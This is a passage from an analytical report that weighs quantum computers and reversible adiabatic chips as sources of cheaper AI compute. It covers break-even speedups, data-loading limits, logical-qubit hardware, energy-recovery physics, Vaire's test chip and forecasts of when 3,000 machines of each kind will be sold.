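where t_Q and t_C are the times for one repetition on each machine and S is the gain from running conventional processors in parallel. They applied it to simulated annealing, a conventional optimisation method that makes random changes to a solution and accepts bad ones less and less often. With 512 variables, one repetition takes 0.44 seconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on one conventional processor core.

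| Speedup | One processor core | Parallel gain of 1,000 | Parallel gain of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (d = 2) | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic (d = 4) | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known algorithm for this problem. The other rows show how much the break-even time depends on the size of the speedup. Faster error correction would help less than a larger speedup. With gates 100 times as fast and a parallel gain of 1,000, the quadratic case still takes 32 days to break even.

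Hoefler and colleagues calculated how much work each repetition can involve if the quantum computer has to overtake a single specialised chip within about two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, the limit is 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication, so even one is too many. A cubic speedup allows 45,800 multiplications and a quartic one 2.8 million. They list many current proposals for speeding up machine learning training as likely dead ends because they offer only quadratic speedups. Evaluating a large neural network once takes billions of multiplications, so by the same reasoning even a quartic speedup would be too small for a search that tests whole networks. Ordinary training already avoids most of that search by using the measured errors to calculate which way to adjust each weight.

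### Exponential speedups and the data problem

Much larger speedups exist for a few problems. The time a conventional computer needs to simulate molecules exactly, or to factor a large number with known methods, grows exponentially or nearly so with the size of the problem, but a quantum computer's time grows much more slowly. In 2009, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm that seemed to bring a similar gain to linear algebra. For suitable systems of N equations, its number of steps grows with the logarithm of N. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, so in principle they can hold a solution with a billion entries. Because much of machine learning is linear algebra, many researchers hoped to speed up machine learning in the same way.

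The first obstacle is loading the data. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their future quantum computer could load a billion bits per second, a ten-thousandth of what the A100 can read. Loading 100 billion one-byte weights would take it more than 13 minutes, while the B300 reads them from memory in about 12.5 milliseconds. Measuring the result destroys the quantum state, so the machine would have to reload the data for each run. Reading all the data takes a number of steps proportional to its size, which cancels the exponential speedup. The exceptions are problems where a short formula can generate the data.

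Reading out the answer is just as hard. One run of the 30-qubit example returns at most 30 bits, so reading a billion entries would take at least 33 million runs, even if each entry were only one bit. The algorithm is useful only when a summary of the entries, such as one weighted sum, is enough.

Some speedups also disappeared because conventional algorithms improved. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known alternative. Two years later, Ewin Tang found a conventional algorithm that came close to its speed. The quantum algorithm assumed that the customer data were already stored in a form that makes loading easy. Tang showed that the same form lets a conventional computer quickly sample entries at random, favoring the most important ones, and that a modest sample is enough if customers'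 tastes follow a few patterns. Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, call such results "dequantization". The quantum algorithm for recommendations is still faster, but no longer exponentially so.

### Quantum neural networks and vanishing gradients

Another approach, the variational circuit, imitates ordinary deep learning and does not rely on proofs. The circuit is a sequence of gates with adjustable settings, such as the angle of a rotation. A conventional computer adjusts these settings step by step, much as it would train a neural network.

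In many of these circuits, the effect of each setting on the output shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Researchers call this a barren plateau, because the training program can't find a downhill direction. The output of a quantum computer is also random, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. If the effect halved with every added qubit, adding 20 qubits would require about a trillion times as many runs.

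Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit. In quantum convolutional networks, for instance, the training signal shrinks much more slowly. But Tomašev and colleagues note that a conventional computer can effectively simulate these networks, given suitable measurements of the data. More generally, they find that the circuits that are easiest to train are often the easiest to simulate. They cite as an exception a 2025 experiment by Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues, which used a generative model that is easy to train on a quantum computer but hard for conventional computers to sample from. So far, nobody has found a practical data set that such a model describes well.

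### Claims of a learning advantage in 2026

The most ambitious recent claim is in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a small quantum computer can sort data into two classes, summarise data by their main direction of variation, or solve linear equations with exponentially less memory than a conventional computer needs. The proof relies only on quantum mechanics, so no conventional algorithm can overturn it the way Tang's algorithm overturned the earlier claim.

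Their method, quantum oracle sketching, loads data without storing them. Reversing the sign of an amplitude amounts to rotating it by half a turn in the complex plane, and a machine can do this in many small rotations. Each data sample rotates the amplitude that corresponds to it by a small angle, and the machine then discards the sample. After enough samples, the rotations add up to a good approximation of the whole data set. The number of samples needed is proportional to

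N × Q² / ε

where N is the size of the data set, Q is how many times the algorithm consults it and ε is the error allowed.

Zhao and colleagues estimated how much memory the quantum algorithm would save on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. In their estimates, fewer than 60 logical qubits matched conventional methods that used 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory. They predicted the algorithm's accuracy from mathematical guarantees, without running the full algorithm on a quantum computer or simulating it gate by gate. The conventional methods were general-purpose, and methods tailored to these data sets might need less memory.

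The saving would be worth little money at this scale. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which at four bytes each take up about a quarter of a gigabyte and fit easily on a phone. The advantage could matter for much larger data sets, but loading time grows with the data. At 10^4 error-corrected steps per second and one step per sample, loading a trillion samples would take more than three years, while a single large server could store a trillion numbers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. They hope to shorten the loading by running many of the rotations in parallel.

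In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) tried to adapt the method to existing machines. Current cloud services require a complete program in advance, so users can't feed in new samples while a calculation is running. Markidis therefore had a conventional computer process the samples first and turn them into a fixed circuit, which loses the proven memory advantage. In a test that matched related DNA sequences, the method needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were too long for any current device. One reason is that rotating a single amplitude can involve every qubit in the machine, so it may take many gates.

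Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data are themselves quantum states, for instance from a sensor or a physics experiment. The machine then doesn't have to load classical data, and it can make the states interfere before measuring them. In *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026) simulated a task in which the signs of a state's amplitudes encode a hidden function. The learner has to predict whether the function has the same value at two related inputs. Extrapolating from simulations of at most 22 qubits, they estimated that with 30 to 40 noisy qubits, a learner that measured each state first would need months or years of measurements, at a million per second, to match one that processed the states directly. The result supports an early demonstration on real hardware. But Danaci and colleagues call the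 problem "contrived", and the text, images and code that train today's AI models aren't quantum data.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more speculative use, in which a module with fewer than 300 logical qubits would sit beside a language model and record everything that ever passed through it. The user could ask only certain questions about the record, and only a limited number of times. McClean, one of the three researchers, also worked on Zhao and colleagues' paper, which argues for quantum advantages, and on Babbush and colleagues' paper, which argues against quadratic ones.

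### Training data and materials from quantum simulation

A quantum computer could also help AI indirectly, by producing data for conventional models to learn from. Chemists already use AI models to predict the properties of molecules and materials, but the models are unreliable where conventional simulations fail and experiments are difficult. Accurate quantum simulations of a few thousand such cases could provide the missing data. Tomašev and colleagues suspect this will be the first contribution of quantum computers to AI with a real-world effect. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising application, because the inputs are small and the speedup can be exponential.

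This route uses a result that otherwise counts against quantum machine learning. *Quantum machine learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, explains that a conventional model with enough training data can match a quantum model even when conventional computers can't simulate the underlying circuit. Once a quantum computer has generated the examples, a GPU may be able to train and run the model, so a few shared quantum computers might be enough for a whole industry.

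Simulations might also lead to better materials for conventional chips, such as insulators for the wires, but the possible gain is limited, as explained earlier, and a manufacturer would need years to turn a promising simulated material into a production process. So far, AI has probably done more for quantum computing than the reverse. AlphaQubit, a neural network from Google, works out which errors have occurred in a logical qubit, and its second version does so in less than a microsecond per round.

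### The hardware at the end of 2026

The number of logical qubits in a machine is hard to interpret without their error rate. Helios has 98 physical qubits. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Top Quantum Hardware Companies 2026 By Modality* (2026) reports that it had 48 logical qubits at its launch in November 2025, about one for every two physical qubits. A code that Quantinuum demonstrated in September 2026 uses ten physical qubits for each logical one, so Helios could hold nine. The code behind the October record uses up to 37, so Helios could hold only two.

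The October record measured how well a logical qubit keeps its information, which is easier than computing with it. According to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*, the comparable figure for Google's Willow chip is 772 errors per million rounds, about 150 times the rate on Helios. But a simple operation between two logical qubits on Helios failed about seven times in 100,000, so a program with a million such operations would have about 70 errors.

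The largest calculation with logical qubits described here came from IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago in July. It used 70 logical qubits and 2,415 operations between pairs of them, and took about 15 minutes. The machine produced random samples from a complicated distribution, a task with no direct use in AI, but the researchers could also estimate how accurately it had worked. IBM says leading conventional methods would take infeasibly long. Such claims sometimes fail later. The 2025 workshop report describes an earlier simulation of a magnetic material that seemed infeasible for conventional computers until their programs made better use of the problem's structure.

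A third design uses neutral atoms held in place by lasers. In November 2025, a team led by Harvard combined the main elements of error correction in a system of 448 atoms. In Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025), lead researcher Dolev Bluvstein calls the design "conceptually scalable" but says many technical challenges remain on the way to millions of qubits.

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that the first practical advantages, such as certain physics simulations, will come from machines that can perform 10^6 to 10^9 operations before an error spoils the result, and that broad usefulness in chemistry, materials science and optimisation will take 10^9 to 10^12. IBM's calculation used a few thousand. Speed also matters. At 17 milliseconds per gate, a trapped-ion machine would need over six months to run a billion gates in a row, while a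 superconducting machine at 170 microseconds per gate would need about two days.

Quantinuum expects its first fully fault-tolerant computer, Apollo, to be available by 2029, and IBM plans to deliver its own, Starling, in 2029, according to Constellation Research's *Quantum computing* (2026). A fault-tolerant machine corrects errors throughout a calculation, fast enough to keep them from accumulating. Past roadmaps give some reason for caution. In early 2024, the neutral-atom company QuEra, which works with the Harvard team, planned a machine with 10,000 physical qubits for 2026, 22 times as many as the Harvard team used in its November 2025 system.

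### By what year will 3,000 be sold?

The *Long list of AI questions* asks when 3,000 quantum computers will have been sold but doesn't define a quantum computer. The best public count is The Quantum Insider's *How many quantum computers have been sold?* (2026), which lists 144 sales and 18 leases between 2013 and early 2026. The median deal is worth about $10 million, and most buyers are supercomputing centres, research institutes and government laboratories. The count is a minimum because companies don't announce every sale, especially sales to military customers and sales within China.

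Sales aren't clearly accelerating. Deals of all kinds rose from four or five a year around 2020 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 39 in 2025. Even at 54 machines a year, the total would not reach 3,000 until the late 2070s. Demand for whole machines may also stay low because most companies rent time on quantum computers through the cloud, as The Quantum Insider's *Who buys quantum computers?* explains.

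Desktop teaching machines are much closer to the target. SpinQ's *The Surprising Global Footprint of Quantum Computers in 2025* (2025) claims that the company has placed more than 500 of them in over 30 countries. Nobody has audited the figure, but it works out to about 90 a year since the first model went on sale in 2020. At that rate, the 3,000th sale would come around 2053, or around 2035 if annual sales grew by 20 per cent a year. A single large school programme could bring the date forward considerably, since 3,000 machines at $50,000 each would cost $150 million.

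| Type of machine | Known sales | Cost of 3,000 | When 3,000 might be sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop teaching machines | More than 500, by SpinQ's own count | Up to $150 million | Around 2035 with moderate growth |
| Annealers | 15 deals by D-Wave, the main maker | Unknown | No date in sight at the present rate |
| All machines in The Quantum Insider's count | 162 sales and leases | About $30 billion at the median price | Late 2070s at the record rate of 2024 |
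| Useful fault-tolerant machines | None | Unknown | Some time after 2029, probably much later |

Sales of teaching machines could make the answer to the question "yes" without affecting AI at all. Tom's Hardware's *SpinQ Introduces Trio of Portable Quantum Computers* expresses doubt that these machines will be part of the future of quantum computing, and 3,000 separate two-qubit machines can't work together as one machine with 6,000 qubits. Useful fault-tolerant machines could affect AI even if the answer is "no". A few dozen of them, shared through the cloud, might supply all the chemical data AI developers want, and the number sold would still be far below 3,000.

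## Reversible computers and how they recover energy

All the operations of a quantum computer except measurement can run backwards, so each state determines the one before it. A reversible computer shares this property but uses ordinary bits and is designed to save energy. Whether the energy saving would also raise FLOP per dollar depends on how much extra hardware it requires.

### Gates that keep their inputs

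A step is logically reversible if each output could have come from only one input, according to IEEE's *Reversible Computing*. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is reversible, but an AND gate is not, because three of its four input pairs give 0. If all four pairs are equally likely, the inputs hold two bits of information and the output holds about 0.81, so the gate erases about 1.19 bits per operation.

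The Toffoli gate does the work of an AND gate without erasing anything. It has three inputs and three outputs:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c ⊕ ab)

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The gate leaves a and b unchanged and flips c if both of them are 1. If c starts as 0, the third output is a AND b. If c starts as 1, the third output is the opposite of a AND b, and designers can build any logic circuit from that operation. Applying the gate a second time restores the original value of c.

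Intermediate results pile up in a reversible computer. To check whether four bits are all 1, a circuit can compute p = a AND b, q = c AND d, and then r = p AND q. It no longer needs p and q, but resetting them would erase information. Running the first two gates again returns p and q to zero without erasing information. The calculation then takes five gates rather than three and leaves only the inputs and the answer.

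### Bennett's construction

In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to make any computation reversible. The computer runs the program forwards and records every result that it would otherwise overwrite. It then copies the answer onto blank bits, which erases nothing, and runs the program backwards, which turns the record back into blank bits and leaves only the input and the answer.

This takes about twice as long as the original program, and the record needs memory in proportion to the number of steps. Bennett later found a method that uses much less memory but takes more time. For a program with 1,024 stages, the simple method runs about 2,048 stages and stores up to 1,024 intermediate results. The later method saves the halfway result, uses it to reach the end, and then reruns the first half backwards to clear it. It repeats this procedure within each half, down to single stages. It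 never stores more than 11 results at once, but it runs 3^10, or 59,049, stages, about 58 times as many as the original.

Much of the arithmetic in a neural network needs less overhead than this. Adding w × x to a running total is reversible as long as the weight and the input stay in memory, because the computer can recompute the product and subtract it. But rounding the total or setting a negative output to zero erases information, so the computer has to save that information first and clear it later.

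### Why slow charging saves energy

Reversible gates don't save energy by themselves, as *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) points out. A Toffoli gate made of ordinary CMOS still turns ½CV² of energy into heat whenever a wire changes voltage. To avoid this loss, the circuit must also be adiabatic, which here means changing voltages gradually.

In an ordinary gate, the voltage across the transistor averages V/2 while the wire charges. An adiabatic circuit keeps it much lower by using a supply whose voltage rises steadily from 0 to V over a time T. The wire's voltage stays close behind. The current is the charge divided by the time, CV/T. A current I in a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the loss over the whole rise is

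(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) CV²

The formula holds when T is much longer than RC, which is roughly the time the wire would take to charge from a fixed supply. If RC is 1 picosecond and T is 1 nanosecond, the loss is 0.001 CV² instead of 0.5 CV², or 500 times less. If V is 0.7 volts, the transistor has only 0.7 millivolts across it, compared with an average of 350 millivolts in the ordinary circuit.

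When the supply voltage falls at the same rate, the charge flows back into the supply with the same small loss. If a cycle consists of a rise, a hold, a fall and a pause, each lasting 1 nanosecond, the circuit runs at 250 megahertz, compared with 2,100 megahertz for AMD's MI300X.

Slow charging works only if the logic is also reversible. To drain a wire gradually, a circuit has to connect it to a supply that starts at the wire's voltage, so some other signal must still indicate whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. A reversible circuit keeps its inputs, which provide that signal. A circuit that has erased its inputs can only connect the wire to a fixed voltage and lose the stored energy as heat.

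That loss is far above the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can produce. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), which describes software for designing adiabatic circuits, puts CV² for one gate in a 45-nanometre process at about 720,000 times the limit. Reversible logic is therefore useful long before chips approach that limit.

Designers also have to avoid turning a transistor on while there is a voltage across it or off while current is flowing through it. Doing either can lose a substantial amount of energy, according to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021).

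### What reduces the saving

Thornton writes the energy that a real adiabatic circuit loses per cycle as a sum of three terms:

E(T) = (RC/T) CV² + E_fixed + P_leak × T

P_leak is the power that leaks through transistors that are off, and the energy it wastes grows with T. If leakage wastes as much energy as charging during the nanosecond ramp in the example above, the saving falls from 500-fold to 250-fold. No other ramp time would do better, because any change would increase one loss by more than it reduced the other.

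E_fixed is a loss that running the circuit more slowly can't reduce. Some adiabatic designs use fewer transistors per gate but can't drain a wire completely. For two of the eight designs that Thornton's software supports, the fixed loss is about a tenth of CV² per cycle, which limits the saving to about tenfold.

Adiabatic circuits also charge and drain their wires in every cycle, whereas an ordinary wire produces heat only when its value changes. If an ordinary wire changes value in one cycle out of five, it loses 0.1 CV² per cycle on average. The adiabatic wire in the example loses 0.002 CV², so the saving is 50-fold instead of 500-fold. Most designs also carry each signal together with its opposite, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, and undoing intermediate results requires more gates.

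The most serious loss may be in the power supply. Between cycles, the returned energy is usually stored in a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor (a coil or a folded wire) and the chip's capacitance. In each cycle, about as much energy flows into the chip as into an ordinary one, and the inductor's resistance wastes part of it. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) calculates the effect for a 100-watt chip of one square centimetre running at 1 gigahertz. Copper inductors of the same area as the chip would limit the energy saving to 6-fold or 13-fold, depending on their shape, even if nothing else wasted energy. With the better inductor, logic that could otherwise save 500-fold would save a little under 13-fold overall.

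DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which have no resistance and can store more energy in the same area. In a simulation, his power supply recycled about 29/30 of the energy each cycle. But superconductors need refrigeration, and he estimates that converting a large AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would take hundreds of layers of inductors, compared with one or two in his cryogenic examples.

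### Which machines a buyer could call reversible

A useful definition of a reversible computer requires its main arithmetic circuits to keep or undo their intermediate results and return most of their switching energy to the power supply. The wording in the *Long list of AI questions*, computers "which employ reversible computation", is less useful because it literally includes any laptop running a reversible program, and even quantum computers.

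| Machine | Avoids erasing information | Recovers energy | Reversible computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip running a reversible program | Only in the program | No | No |
| Ordinary chip with a resonant clock | No | Only from the clock wires | No |
| Adiabatic chip that erases some results | Partly | Partly | Borderline |
| Adiabatic chip with reversible logic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantum computer | Yes, between measurements | No | Only by a literal reading |

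Chips with resonant clocks are the easiest to mistake for reversible computers. Digital chips send a regular clock signal to their circuits, and a resonator can recycle some of that signal's energy. But the logic still works in the ordinary way, so the resonator can't save more energy than the clock would have used.

### More silicon for the same work

Adiabatic circuits save energy by running slowly, so a buyer needs more of them to do the same work in the same time. This is the main economic objection to reversible computers. An hour on NVIDIA's Rubin costs its owner $3.61, of which about 48 cents is for electricity, cooling and power equipment and $3.13 is for everything else. A reversible chip that used no energy would therefore be more expensive than Rubin if its hardware cost over 15 per cent more for the same speed. Doubling the number of transistors would probably raise the hardware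 cost by more than that.

Slowing the chip down makes the problem worse. Suppose a reversible chip running at its full clock rate matches Rubin's speed, price and power use. The energy it loses per operation is proportional to 1/T, so halving the clock rate halves that loss. The table gives the cost of matching one Rubin's output for an hour at different clock rates.

| Clock rate | Chips needed | FLOP per joule | Cost per hour | FLOP per dollar |
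|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | $3.61 | 1 |
| Half | 2 | 2 | $6.50 | 0.56 |
| Quarter | 4 | 4 | $12.64 | 0.29 |

Running a reversible computer 1 per cent slower adds about 1 per cent to the hardware cost and cuts the energy cost by about 1 per cent. This saves money only when energy costs more than hardware, which would require hardware to become about 6.5 times cheaper while energy and cooling costs stayed the same.

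Hardware could eventually become much cheaper, which would matter for the late part of the biological anchors model. If it cost a thousandth of what it does today, the cheapest choice would be to run the chips about 12 times slower. The total cost would be about 8 cents instead of 48, a sixfold gain in FLOP per dollar. This gain is useful but far smaller than the 7,000-fold gain for which Cotra found no source in silicon. It also assumes that leakage and resonators cause no problems at the lower speed.

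### When power or heat is the limit

FirstPrinciples, a science website, quotes Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible computing company Vaire, as saying that halving the clock rate reduces energy by a factor of four. The factor of four applies to the power a chip draws, because each operation takes half the energy and the chip performs half as many operations per second. Twice as many chips can then do the original work with half the power, which would help data centres that can't get more electricity at a reasonable price.

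A site that is short of power could go further and use its whole supply. A 100-megawatt site could replace 40,000 Rubin chips with 160,000 reversible chips running at half speed, since each would draw a quarter of the power, and it would do twice as much computing. The owner would have to buy four reversible chips in place of each Rubin chip. That makes sense only if power is much scarcer than chips, and chips can be scarce too, as the rise in GPU rents in 2026 shows.

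Ordinary chips can also save energy by running more slowly at a lower voltage, but they soon reach the lowest voltage at which they work reliably. An adiabatic circuit can keep saving energy by slowing down until leakage or fixed losses account for most of the energy it loses.

Stacking is another reason to accept slow chips, because heat limits how much work a stack of ordinary layers can do. With adiabatic circuits, four layers at half speed would produce as much heat as one at full speed but do twice the work. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that packing cooler chips closer together would save space, materials and the time spent moving data.

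The buyer still has to pay for four layers, so the case for stacking depends on layers becoming cheap. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) assumes they will when it argues that reversible CMOS could outperform conventional chips within the same limits on size, cost and power. Cheap layers are possible in principle, because flash memory makers add layers without repeating all the expensive steps for each one, but nobody yet makes fast logic transistors this way.

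AI workloads are a good match for reversible computers. Thornton doubts that adiabatic circuits will become general-purpose processors but expects them to suit repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, including the arithmetic in AI accelerators. In an interview in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Cool Runnings*, Vaire also says its design suits tasks that many processors can share.

### Forty years of test chips

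In 1984, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, recommended applying reversible logic to integrated circuits. In 1993, Saed Younis and Thomas Knight at MIT showed how to build complete adiabatic circuits, including ones with memory, from CMOS. The RevComp Project lists an early chip by Michael Frank and colleagues that simulated colliding billiard balls, a simple reversible system that can in principle perform any computation.

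DeBenedictis counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a product. He describes a loop in which each new project gets funding for a milestone that earlier projects had already reached. He blames poor inductors, but he has an interest in that explanation because he is proposing better ones. Still, his calculation fits the modest savings on record. Simulations of one reversible design in an old 0.35-micrometre process showed a tenfold saving, and measurements of another adiabatic design in a 0.13-micrometre process showed a saving of about fivefold.

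### Vaire Computing

Vaire, founded in London in 2021, is the best-known company trying to sell reversible chips for AI. In 2024 it hired Frank, who had patented a resonator for reversible chips the year before. Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, uses a 22-nanometre CMOS process and handles data at 500 megahertz.

Vaire had expected the chip's resonator to recycle 50 per cent of the energy. That figure came from computer simulations, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, written before the company received the chip. The headline of Kahn's (2025) *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* reports a 50 per cent saving in initial tests.

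The detailed results are lower. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, and describes them as the energy reclaimed relative to what a conventional circuit would waste. A circuit can't reclaim more energy than it would otherwise lose, so each factor is probably the conventional circuit's loss divided by Ice River's. On that reading, the array wastes 44 per cent less energy than a conventional circuit and the adder 29 per cent less.

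The adder is the better guide to a future processor, because an array of capacitors does no computation. Vaire calls the recovery "net", so the figures should include losses in the resonator. But leading AI chips become about 40 per cent more efficient each year, so the adder's improvement by a factor of 1.41 equals roughly one year of ordinary progress. If all of Rubin's circuits used 29 per cent less energy at no extra cost, an hour's use would be about 4 per cent cheaper. Ice River also does not meet the definition above, because neither circuit recovers most of its energy.

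Vaire's plans have become less definite. Fierce Sensors' *What is reversible computing?* reported that the company would launch its first silicon for devices outside data centres in early 2025 and expected to have data centre chips within four or five years. The company's description in AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing* now refers only to "a pathway to production silicon this decade". Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* says the early silicon is meant as a proof of concept, not for commercial use.

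MIT Technology Review included Earley in its 2026 list of Innovators Under 35, published in September. The German magazine t3n (2026) describes Vaire's work in similar terms to Peddie, calling the company's component promising but saying that further demonstrators must follow.

### Superconducting bits and the cost of cooling

Physicists have also tested how little energy a single bit needs. They have approached or reached the Landauer limit with superconducting circuits, magnetic molecules and microscopic beads held by lasers. These experiments support Landauer's account of erasure, but they don't show that anyone can build a computer from such parts.

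Superconducting logic is closer to a working technology. In the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron, a bit is the direction of a current in a superconducting loop, and a ramped supply changes the loop's state gradually. Thornton notes that the design already has open-source software for laying out circuits. The design is adiabatic but usually not reversible, because its standard gate takes three bits and outputs only the majority value, and a reversible version has to keep more outputs.

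*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, October 2026) reports a bit that works at 4.2 kelvin, about −269°C. The bit uses a vortex, which is current circulating around a thread of magnetic field, in a strip of niobium 55 nanometres thick. The vortex can rest in either of two spots a few nanometres apart, which stand for 0 and 1. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth while a magnetic sensor tracked its position. The heat was too small to measure, so the researchers calculated the energy from the force on the vortex and its movement.

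A full cycle used as little as four times the Landauer limit. A cycle moves the vortex twice, whereas an erasure moves it only half the time, since it may already be in the right spot. The experiment couldn't perform a true erasure, so Fridman and colleagues simulated one and found that it would use about five times the limit at 150 kilohertz. They estimate about ten times the limit at 250 megahertz.

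The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so at 4.2 kelvin it is 71 times lower than at 300. Refrigeration cancels this advantage. Moving heat Q from a temperature T_cold to a warmer room at T_room takes work of at least

Q × (T_room − T_cold) / T_cold

This comes to about 70 joules for each joule of heat removed at 4.2 kelvin. Adding the original joule gives 71, exactly the factor by which cooling lowered the limit. Real refrigerators need more energy, and one in the table uses 1,000 joules for each joule it removes.

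| Energy per bit | Joules | Multiple of the room-temperature limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vortex bit, without refrigeration | 2.0 × 10^-22 | 0.07 |
| Vortex bit, with a perfect refrigerator | 1.4 × 10^-20 | 5 |
| Vortex bit, with 1,000 joules of cooling per joule | 2.0 × 10^-19 | 70 |
| One gate in 45-nanometre CMOS | 2.1 × 10^-15 | 720,000 |

Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, makes the same objection to the claim that the bit is a million times more efficient than today's chips. With a refrigerator that uses 1,000 joules for each joule of heat it removes, a million-fold advantage would shrink to a thousand-fold. Even a thousand-fold overstates the advantage, because the comparison leaves out the circuits that write and read the bit.

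In the spot used for the fivefold estimate, the bit would also lose its contents within a fraction of a millisecond, because heat alone makes the vortex jump about 7,000 times a second. Two other spots held the vortex far more securely but took more energy to switch. The bits are also large. A vortex memory made by another group takes up one square micrometre per bit, so a square centimetre would hold 12.5 megabytes, a twentieth of the cache in the MI300X.

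Reversible logic can be more attractive in electronics that have to be kept cold anyway. Some quantum computers use control chips at about 4 kelvin, where each watt saved also saves hundreds of watts or more of cooling. One such chip, Horse Ridge, gives off 10 to 165 milliwatts of heat. DeBenedictis calculates that a single layer of superconducting inductors could power a reversible version of its digital circuits, and the gradual voltage changes should disturb the qubits less than ordinary switching does. He considers this one of the first plausible markets for reversible logic, but it would not increase the supply of AI compute.

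### What is on sale

No company appears to sell a reversible computer or a reversible AI chip. In late November 2026, Vaire's website listed its team, investors and press coverage but no product. The company said there that it believes "all computation will be reversible in 15 years". A first product for AI would need a processor that runs useful programs, but Vaire has published energy measurements only for a capacitor array and an adder.

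## What selling in volume means, and what forecasters have predicted

Three of the four hardware questions in the *Long list of AI questions* are about when buyers will have bought 3,000 machines of a given kind. The list gives no reason for that number. It uses 10,000 for fully self-driving cars, so these thresholds probably mark the point at which a product has clearly left the laboratory, which can happen without any effect on AI.

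### How much computing 3,000 machines would add

Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates for five large designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) add up to about 10.2 million chips in the year to September 2025. The threshold of 3,000 chips is 0.03 per cent of that, or roughly what the five companies shipped every two and a half hours. It was already low in 2023, when Sempere and his co-authors wrote their questions and NVIDIA and Google alone shipped about 2.3 million chips. Sales have grown since. According to Epoch AI, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

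New chips are also faster than old ones, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of NVIDIA's H100. A Rubin counts as about nine H100s, and 3,000 Rubins equal about 26,500. The five designers sold 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold over the following year, as Epoch AI's trend implies, the designers sold almost 10 million in the same quarter of 2026, and 3,000 Rubins would be less than 0.3 per cent of that. They would also be only about a third of the 80,000 H100-equivalents that the largest data centre held in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since.

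The result changes completely with the speed of each machine:

| 3,000 machines of this kind | Rubin chips with the same peak speed |
|---|---|
| Two-qubit teaching computers | None |
| Optical processors like Lightmatter's Envise | 11 |
| Machines as fast as Rubin | 3,000 |
| The large optical processor that Anderson and colleagues propose | About 340,000 |

Three thousand of the proposed optical processors would equal nearly a third of the AI compute sold in a quarter, while a university department could buy 3,000 Envises with its computing budget. A forecast of when the 3,000th processor will be sold is therefore almost useless for predicting AI progress unless the question also sets a minimum speed.

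### First sale, volume sale and share of compute

A first sale shows that somebody will pay for a machine, perhaps only to study it. Optical processors and quantum computers have both been sold. Selling in volume shows that the maker can build the machine repeatedly and that customers have found a use for it. Supplying a noticeable share of the world's compute, say 1 per cent of a year's sales, would take far more machines. At the sales rate estimated for late 2026, it would take about 44,000 a year, each as fast as Rubin. That number keeps rising, since the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

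The condition in Cotra's model differs slightly from all three. The model uses the price per FLOP that a developer pays for a whole training run, so a new machine has to be cheaper for training and available in large enough numbers to supply the run. A run that cost $100 billion at the B300's lowest hourly price would occupy ten million B300s for six months. Even if a new machine were ten times as fast as the B300, manufacturers would have to build a million of them to supply such a run.

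AMD's stacked MI300X shows why a large share isn't enough. By Epoch AI's figures, AMD shipped about 34,000 of them in the first quarter of 2024 and half a million in total by September 2025. That total has the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, or about 4 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026). A three-dimensional processor has therefore passed every volume threshold, but little of its speed comes from stacking, and it hasn't made compute noticeably cheaper than the existing trend would have.

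### Forecasts on record

Barnett asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, *Will photonic tensor cores be ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030?* A photonic tensor core is an optical processor for matrix multiplication. The closest equivalent for reversible computing on Manifold, where users bet with play money, is *Will there be a mass-produced reversible computer on the market by 2032?* The table adds some related questions.

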